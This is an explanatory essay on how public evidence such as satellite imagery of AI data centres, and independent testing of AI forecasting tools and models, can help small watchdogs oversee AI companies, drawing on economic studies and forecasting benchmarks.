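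The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar but private model that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to businesses for forecasting and other commercial uses. The paper also notes that Epoch's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so a beginner would struggle to repeat the work.

Paying customers may not get better answers. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The rankings may measure different things, and outsiders can check only Epoch's.

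### What AI can do in an investigation

Epoch's researchers use AI tools to search for addresses, permits and company statements, but do some of the searching and checking by hand. Investigative journalists have tested whether AI can also interpret images.

In June 2025, Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public evidence, asked 20 AI models where 25 travel photos were taken. It compared their answers with those from Google Lens, an image search tool. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens and the rest did worse. With only 25 photos, a narrow win could be luck. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* names ChatGPT o4-mini-high as the June winner and reports that Bellingcat repeated the test two months later because newer models had come out.

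Chatbots did badly in Bellingcat's first test in 2023, so the new models had improved quickly. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted by Willison (2025), compared them to an electric whisk replacing a hand whisk. The work goes faster, but the cook still has to check the result.

In the experiments in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, models were best at finding where a photo was taken, worse at finding when, and worst at naming the photographer. A model that got the location wrong often went on to get the date and photographer wrong too. NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) reports an image verification study in which chatbots answered only 14 of 280 questions (5%) completely correctly. These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

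An automated investigator also needs to search the web, where it can pick up false claims. NewsMeter cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading models repeated false information 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year the models began searching the web in real time, and the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31% to almost zero. If the 18% and 35% are shares of all questions, the error rate among answered questions rose from about 26% to 35%, which means much of the increase came from the models answering more questions.

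An explanation of why someone did something is harder to check than a location. Forethought imagines a tool that compares conflicting accounts of a hack and gives a 23% chance that a foreign state was responsible and a 77% chance that an insider was. Forethought warns that such tools could make guesses look more certain than they are, and suggests having them make predictions that people can test later. A watchdog could do this for data centres by recording when it expects each site to open and checking how often it was right.

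### When public evidence narrows the gap

Suppose everyone gets the same public information, P, and insiders also have private information, R. Public evidence could still help close the gap, even though only insiders know R, because how much R is worth can depend on P.

Suppose a law limits how much power a data centre may use. A company knows whether it has broken the law, but outsiders can only guess, and are right half the time. If satellite images then let outsiders judge correctly 90% of the time, this public evidence has given them most of the information that only the company had.

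Public evidence can also make private information more useful. Suppose two AI companies are each equally likely to finish a data centre in the first or second half of the year, and people want to predict whether both will finish in the same half. The first company knows only its own schedule, so its predictions are right half the time, the same as everyone else's. Satellite images then reveal the second company's schedule. The first company can now answer with certainty, but outsiders don't know the first company's schedule, so they are still right only half the time.

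| Question | Insider's accuracy, before and after | Outsider's accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the company broken the limit? | 100%, 100% | 50%, 90% | 50 points, 10 points |
| Will both finish in the same half of the year? | 50%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 0 points, 50 points |

The gap shrinks when P helps people without R more than people with R, and it grows when the reverse is true. Epoch's database probably has both effects. The public can use it to learn roughly how much computing power a company has, but so can the company's rivals, who can combine that information with their own plans. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists investors among the intended users, along with the public, researchers and policymakers.

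Regulators can get private information too. If a company reports that a site uses 200 MW but its cooling equipment suggests 300 MW, a regulator with the right powers can ask for the electricity bills. A charity could notice the discrepancy but couldn't demand an explanation. In this case the public evidence is most useful to the regulator, which is a cautious actor.

### Cheap satellite images and gold

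NASA launched its first Landsat satellite in 1972. It was meant mainly for agriculture, but geologists found that its images also showed faults in the Earth's crust, where gold often occurs. Anyone could buy the images for about $10 to $50 each.

Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, used gaps in the programme as a natural experiment. He divided the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each about 185 kilometres across. Some blocks got a usable image early and others years later, partly because tape recorders on the satellites failed and clouds hid the ground. He compared how gold discoveries changed in blocks with and without images, using a database of 740 major discoveries between 1950 and 1990.

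Blocks with images became almost twice as likely to report a discovery. Discoveries by small exploration companies, called juniors, rose by a factor of 5.8, compared with about 1.7 for large, established companies. In the published version, Nagaraj's *The Private Impact of Public Data*, the juniors' share rose from about 10% to 25%.

A cheap map can help newcomers more than large companies. Suppose a gold deposit is worth 100 and each place has a 10% chance of having one, so exploring a place yields 10 on average, before costs. A large company with its own surveys can explore a place for 5, but a newcomer would have to spend 20 and stays away. A public map then shows that a quarter of the places have a 30% chance and the rest about 3%. Exploring a promising place now yields 30 on average, so the newcomer starts exploring. The large company gains less because it was already exploring and mainly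 learns which places to avoid.

Nagaraj couldn't check which companies used the images, because NASA's partners no longer have the records of who bought them. He also found that in places with unstable politics or uncertain regulations, the images helped large companies but not small ones. This result is less certain than the main one because he measured political and regulatory conditions with a survey from 2014, decades after most of the discoveries.

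### Expensive satellite images and car parks

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over shops and count the cars outside. In 2011 RS Metrics began selling daily counts from satellite images of retailers' car parks. Access cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and customers also had to pay people to analyse the data.

Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, studied 44 US retailers with satellite coverage between 2011 and 2017. They calculated that buying shares in retailers whose car parks were getting fuller, and betting against those whose car parks were emptying, would have returned 4.76% over the three days around quarterly results. About two-thirds of that return came from the bets against retailers.

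To measure the data's effect on other investors, they compared these retailers with similar competitors that had no satellite coverage, before and after the coverage began. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, became better at predicting bad results, while individual investors became worse at predicting results. For the covered retailers, a typical increase in individual investors' net buying before the results was associated with a return 2.6 percentage points lower than for the competitors. A common measure of trading costs rose by 19%, a sign that dealers feared better-informed customers.

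The public also gained little from more accurate share prices at first, because it took about three years for prices, on average, to reflect the news from the car parks any earlier.

These results don't prove that short sellers took the money directly from individuals, and Katona and colleagues make no such claim. RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover, so the covered retailers may have differed from their competitors in other ways. The method for recognising individuals' trades also missed 65% of them in a later experiment.

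Professionals could lose as well. Bonelli and Foucault found in *Displaced by Big Data?* (2024) that fund managers became worse at choosing shares in covered retailers, especially if they relied on traditional strengths such as industry knowledge. Their expertise lost value because others could buy a substitute.

*Dividend Policy in the Era of Big Data* argues that the same images narrowed a different gap, between retailers' managers and outside investors, and let those investors monitor managers better. A hedge fund could learn how a shop was doing before its managers announced it, while an ordinary shareholder had to wait. Whether information became more equal therefore depends on whether hedge funds are compared with managers or with ordinary shareholders.

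### What this suggests for AI oversight

The gold and car-park studies can't show that price alone explains who gained, because they differ in more than the price of the images. Landsat increased the number of gold discoveries, so one company could gain without another losing, whereas in short-term share trading one side's profit is mostly another side's loss.

They still suggest that Epoch's free database will help small organisations more than SemiAnalysis's paid one. A watchdog deciding which data centre to investigate, like a newcomer choosing where to explore, needs a good enough reason to pick one site over another. It can use the free database for this even if a big company has better data.

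An important weakness of the comparison is that junior gold companies, though small, employed geologists. A charity with no one who understands cooling systems or AI chips may gain much less from a free database. A group would also have much less to work with in the many places that don't publish permits online.

An AI company that learns from the database about a rival's new site a year before it opens could also speed up its own plans. Keeping the data private wouldn't prevent this, since the company could buy similar data from SemiAnalysis. Publishing the data for free mainly adds readers who couldn't have paid for it.

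### Data that can disappear

Cheap data can become more expensive. In 1985 the US government handed the Landsat satellite programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing them. When the government took the programme back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images freely.

*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examined about 24,000 scientific publications that used or mentioned Landsat. It compared places with many existing images to places with few, because the 1995 improvement in data access should have mattered more where there were more images to buy. Research on the well-covered places grew much faster after 1995, and scientists from developing countries and lower-ranked institutions gained most.

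Sharing may have mattered more than the lower price, though the study can't separate their effects because both changes happened together. A typical study needed at least six images, which cost $26,400 before the price cut and $15,000 after it. If five research groups shared a set, each would pay $3,000. Epoch's decision to share its commissioned images has the same advantage.

Access can also end suddenly for political reasons. In March 2025, during a wider pause in intelligence sharing, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied commercial satellite images, then restored it within days. The images came from Maxar, whose imagery business is now called Vantor and is one of Epoch's suppliers. Image companies have also restricted ordinary customers' access. During the 2026 war with Iran, for example, the US company Planet Labs delayed releasing its images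 of the region.

If Epoch lost its commercial suppliers, it would still have free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel in their sharpest images is ten metres across, so a 5.5-metre cooling fan is smaller than one pixel. Epoch could still see land being cleared and buildings going up, but it couldn't count the fans. As with AI models, a watchdog can reduce the risk by using suppliers in more than one country and keeping its own copies of the images.

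Social media data is easier to lose for good, because a deleted post may not be recoverable, while a data centre will still be there when the next satellite passes. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open to approved researchers at universities and non-profits, but most commercial newsrooms can't use it.

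The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to public data for research on serious risks in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public, if they belong to a research organisation and can show that they can keep the data secure. A six-person charity would probably need a university partner to apply. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

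These rights would help a group study how AI-generated falsehoods spread on a platform, but not find out how much computing power an AI company has or what it is training. The law covers the risks of online services, not the development of AI models.

### What companies can still hide

Forethought worries that the most important facts are often the best hidden. AI data centres are harder to hide than most secrets, though, because they can use as much power as a small city. A company could put the cooling equipment under a roof, but the heat still has to leave the building. Epoch expects Amazon's design without visible fans to become less practical as companies pack more computing power into each building.

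It is much easier to hide what the chips are doing. Satellite images can't show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or what a safety test found. To learn that, an overseer needs the company's records or direct access to the model. The overseer can use public evidence to tell when a company has enough computing power for a much larger model, and so when to request those records or that access.

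Forethought also worries that automated OSINT will encourage people to reveal information more selectively. There is some evidence of similar behaviour in business. Katona and colleagues cite a study in which managers distorted their disclosures when they could trade on inside information.

Suppose that 50 of 100 AI companies have had a serious accident, and that only 40 companies, all of them accident-free, publish their safety records. An automated tool that reads only published records will find no accidents. A better tool would also count the 60 companies that published nothing, of which 50, or 83%, have had an accident.

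The silence is informative only because most companies with clean records publish them. If automated analysis made companies so cautious that only five of the 50 clean companies published, 50 of the 95 silent companies would have had an accident. That is 53%, barely more than the 50% an outsider would have guessed without reading anything. Forethought isn't confident, but it still expects automated OSINT to do more good than harm because public information could be used much better. A legal duty to publish accident records would make the tools more useful, since a missing record would then be a reason to investigate.

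## Who can afford to check the tools

To judge a forecasting tool, a watchdog needs many forecasts with known outcomes, because reading a single forecast doesn't show whether it is good. The seller usually has far more of these forecasts than the watchdog does, so it can advertise accuracy that neither its customers nor a regulator can confirm.

Some buyers can check AI forecasts more easily than others. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy them, and that the startup Mantic has also worked for the British government. A fund can bet a little money on a tool's forecasts for a few months and see whether it profits. FutureSearch offers this kind of evidence with its own $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, which grew by 6% between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, though luck could explain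 a gain of that size. A ministry that asks how a new law will work has no profit or loss to check the forecast against.

### Testing on the future and on the past

Live questions are the safest test because their answers can't leak, but detecting a small difference in skill takes many of them. Metaculus compared bots with professionals on 99 questions in Spring 2026, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions. At $8 a forecast, a watchdog would pay about $10,400 to test one tool that precisely, and then wait months for the outcomes.

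A backtest gives results at once, but someone has to recreate the information that was available on the past date for the tool to search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABENCH, a publicly released kit for doing this. Its 287 questions are all to be answered as if it were 1 July 2026. One is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter, which was published on 13 August, would exceed 0.6%.

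The AI can search the live web and about 20 million news pages that a web archive captured before 1 July. Another AI model screens each live page without access to the question or the answer. It withholds the whole page if any text is too recent or the timing is unclear. In the tests that used live search alone, it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, including some legitimate ones.

When Wang and colleagues repeated 3,087 of the screening decisions with more reasoning, they found 14 pages (0.5%) that had passed but seemed to contain later information. If 0.5% of all pages leak, an AI that reads 20 pages per question will see a leak on about one question in ten, though the leaked information won't always include the answer. Wang and colleagues also wrote some of the questions when the outcomes were already visible, which could have influenced what they asked.

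Even so, a buyer can learn things from the kit that they wouldn't learn from an advertisement. Five models formed a leading group, and two of them, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, have open weights. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, the leading models did about as well as the market. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant answer of 50%. The models that read the most pages usually gained the most from searching. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained little from searching, so a customer who paid for it to do research might have wasted money.

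### How answers leak

An AI can sometimes deduce the answer to a test question from the question itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a tester in 2025 already knows the answer, it must be "no". An AI that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about her health. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions had this flaw. A tool with a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions could improve its overall score to 0.18 by answering that tenth with certainty.

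Search engines cause subtler problems. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the results were mostly about American politics, because the 2021 attack on the US Capitol had influenced the search engine's rankings. Another search returned a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. An AI may also find human forecasts of the same event and copy them, in which case its human-level score isn't evidence that it can forecast.

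Even a small leak can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w is how strongly the leak affects the forecast. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls by a share of

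1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Suppose that, without a leak, a tool would have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would have been 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, and improves the score to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement from knowing the answer. Leaks matter most for events that surprised people, which are also the ones where a seller would most like to show off a good forecast.

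A common way to detect leaks is to compare a model's scores on events from before and after its training data ends. If it does much better on the earlier events, testers suspect that the training data included their outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only events from at least 30 days after each model's training data ended. The training data couldn't have included any of the outcomes, but four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier events. They had a legitimate advantage on those events because their training data was less out of date.

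Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes from a single backtest can't separate leaks from this advantage, however many questions it has, so testers need outside information. They can look for a sudden change in accuracy at the exact date the training data ends, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. They can also compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. A customer who has only a seller's average score can't use either method, because both require the individual forecasts and their dates.

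### Two claims about matching people

In 2024 Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed to have built a superhuman forecaster. A Twitter thread about the claim got more than half a million views within two days, according to *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique from FutureSearch, which sells a competing tool.

The claim depended on a backtest with 177 Metaculus questions. The AI had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But Phan and colleagues had applied a statistical correction only to the AI's forecasts. Without the correction, the AI scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Metaculus objected to this and noted that an informal test on other questions had not reproduced the result. It also thought that wrongly dated search results might have leaked some answers.

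A year later, Alur and colleagues made a more careful claim about AIA Forecaster, the Bridgewater system. In a backtest on two rounds of questions, it scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster scored 0.111, which they called statistically indistinguishable. They reported that 1.65% of the search results contained leaks. They also ran a live test, but it covered only 64 markets and compared the AI with market prices instead of superforecasters. On a harder set of questions from busy markets, the system did worse than the market price, although averaging the two beat either alone.

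Metaculus considered this the best of the parity studies but thought it still couldn't rule out leaks or luck. Since then, the best bots have come close to the professionals in Metaculus's own live tournament. The earlier claims of parity may therefore be true of today's systems even if they weren't true of the ones studied.

### What ForecastBench measures

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leaks by using only questions about the future. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from databases of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A new entry appears on the main leaderboard after 50 days, so that some of its questions have time to resolve.

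In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on this test. The leading system came from the startup Cassi AI. If the superforecasters and this system were equally accurate, the superforecasters would do at least this well against it by chance about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equality but doesn't prove it, since a test with too few questions would also miss a real difference.

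Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, replied that the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and had mostly worked alone. It says teams do consistently better, and that its clients ask about events that are less predictable than most in the test. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

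Good Judgment also suspects that some systems do little more than copy market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each market question, and one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's public data to calculate what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged. On the scale used below, answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

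| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Submitting the price shown | 70.9 |
| The institute's own simple AI models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Of the 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. For a question with a busy market, a small organisation would do better to use the market price than to buy most of these systems.

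The table is less useful to a watchdog whose questions have no market. The simple models that weren't given a market price did barely better than a constant 50%. They had no access to news either, so a commercial tool should beat them easily, but the leaderboard doesn't show by how much. In Good Judgment's example, the Financial Times tested an AI on American interest-rate decisions, and it did about as well as the market. The AI's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices, so it might have done worse without them.

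Even an honest seller can mislead customers with an old score. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. As more questions resolved, the average question became harder, and the benchmark rescaled everyone's score accordingly. A seller who still advertised a tool's April score of 78 in August would make it look better than the superforecasters, although it had scored below them in April.

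### Testing instead of building

Forethought would like rich, public-spirited organisations to build the best tools for finding out what is true, but it doubts there are many. As a compromise, it suggests that poorer organisations with better incentives test other people's tools and publish the results. This could cost less than building tools and would give larger developers a reason to make theirs trustworthy.

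Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench without paying for any of them, because the institute that runs it publishes its data and scoring code. A charity with one good analyst could do similar work. Twenty watchdogs could also split the $10,400 cost of testing a single tool, paying $520 each.

Forethought worries about "trust lock-in", in which an early tool becomes popular before anyone knows whether it deserves to be. The tool then keeps recommending itself over better ones. A charity that publishes a test while customers are still choosing can prevent this more easily than one that has to persuade a government to switch.

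A tester needs rules that prevent sellers from gaming the test. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who thinks a presidential election is a toss-up but answers every related question as if one candidate were certain to win. Half the time, this produces a very high score. A seller could also enter ten versions of its tool and advertise only the best. If each version independently had a 2.5% chance of passing by luck alone, at least one would pass 22% of the time, so the tester should make the seller choose one version in advance.

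Testers with no financial stake in the results may be harder to find than money for testing. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, and Metaculus has paying clients. Several of their criticisms are correct, but a regulator would want to hear from someone with nothing to sell. A small charity could fill that role if it turned down discounts from the companies it tested. It would still need access to the tools, and a seller could refuse access or ban customers from publishing comparisons.

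Forecasting tools are also the easiest to test, because the outcome eventually shows which forecasts were right. Forethought points out that a tool for clarifying concepts has no such test, because people may prefer an explanation that is satisfying but wrong. A charity could compare several tools' assessments of a proposed safety law, but it would have to judge for itself which was best. The proposal works well for forecasts of events in the next few months, but much less well for the advice an organisation would most like to check.

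### The chances of a treaty

A forecasting tool can have a good record that is little help with the decision someone has to make. For example, two AI forecasters put the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%. The difference matters to people who are spending money on such a treaty, but the outcome will hardly show which forecast was better. If there is no treaty, the first tool will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 97.8%, so the evidence will favor the first by a factor of only 1.01.

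A good record on other questions would help only if skill carried over to this one, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does. The treaty depends on how fast AI progresses, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. For example, Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts think such failures came from one big mistake that affected many related questions, and they expect forecasts to improve. Others think the usual method of starting from past frequencies works badly for AI.

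*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that people who are good at short-term forecasts may have learned habits that hurt them on long-term ones. For example, assuming that things will change more slowly than you think helps when forecasting next month but may mislead you about the next decade. Long-term forecasters also get too little feedback to correct the habit.

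Scott Alexander, who asked the tools about the treaty, thinks AI experts have often predicted AI better than superforecasters have. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so AI experts could still have an advantage in their own field.

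To decide whether to stop, the campaigners need to know how much their work changes the chance of a treaty, which even a perfectly accurate forecast of 1% doesn't show. A campaign that raised the chance from 1% to 2% would be worthwhile if a treaty were worth more than 100 times what the campaign cost. Estimating that change is a conditional question, and AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. The test was about a year old when Alexander described it, so newer systems may do better.

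The institute is now trying to test whether AIs can predict the effects of a decision. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and replay it as often as they like to measure the true effect. A tool that failed this test would be a poor source of advice on treaties, and even a tool that passed might make wrong predictions about real governments.

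### Checking the models behind the tools

A regulator may also need to find out whether the underlying model is dangerous, which can cost much more. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, ran 21,730 trials for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Harder tests cost more, and Epoch AI's more recent runs on research mathematics cost over $220,000. A university or a well-funded charity could pay for the Leaderboard's trials, but it would have to pay again whenever a developer releases a new model.

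Staff time can easily cost more than the trials. Several organisations spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards on Fable 5 before its launch. If a tester earns $100,000 a year for about 2,000 hours of work, every 2,000 hours of testing costs two and a half times as much as the Leaderboard's trials. Testers also depend on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and even ENISA had to wait five months for access to a Mythos model.

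Legal powers can replace some of that goodwill. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses. It has begun with requests for information, which cost far less than testing a model but rely on the company's own account of its work.

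Illinois has passed an audit law. Audits can spare a state the expense of building its own testing team, but their reliability depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who relies on an AI company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Small watchdogs gain most if the auditor must publish enough detail for others to check the conclusions.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. This could solve the access problem better than any grant, because the testers could see models before release and watch how staff use them. It could also give the company influence over who examines it and what they may say. The pledges are voluntary. A watchdog could check whether a company has kept its pledge by asking it to name the evaluators and list the unreleased models they have tested. The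 evaluators would also need the right to publish critical findings without the company's approval.
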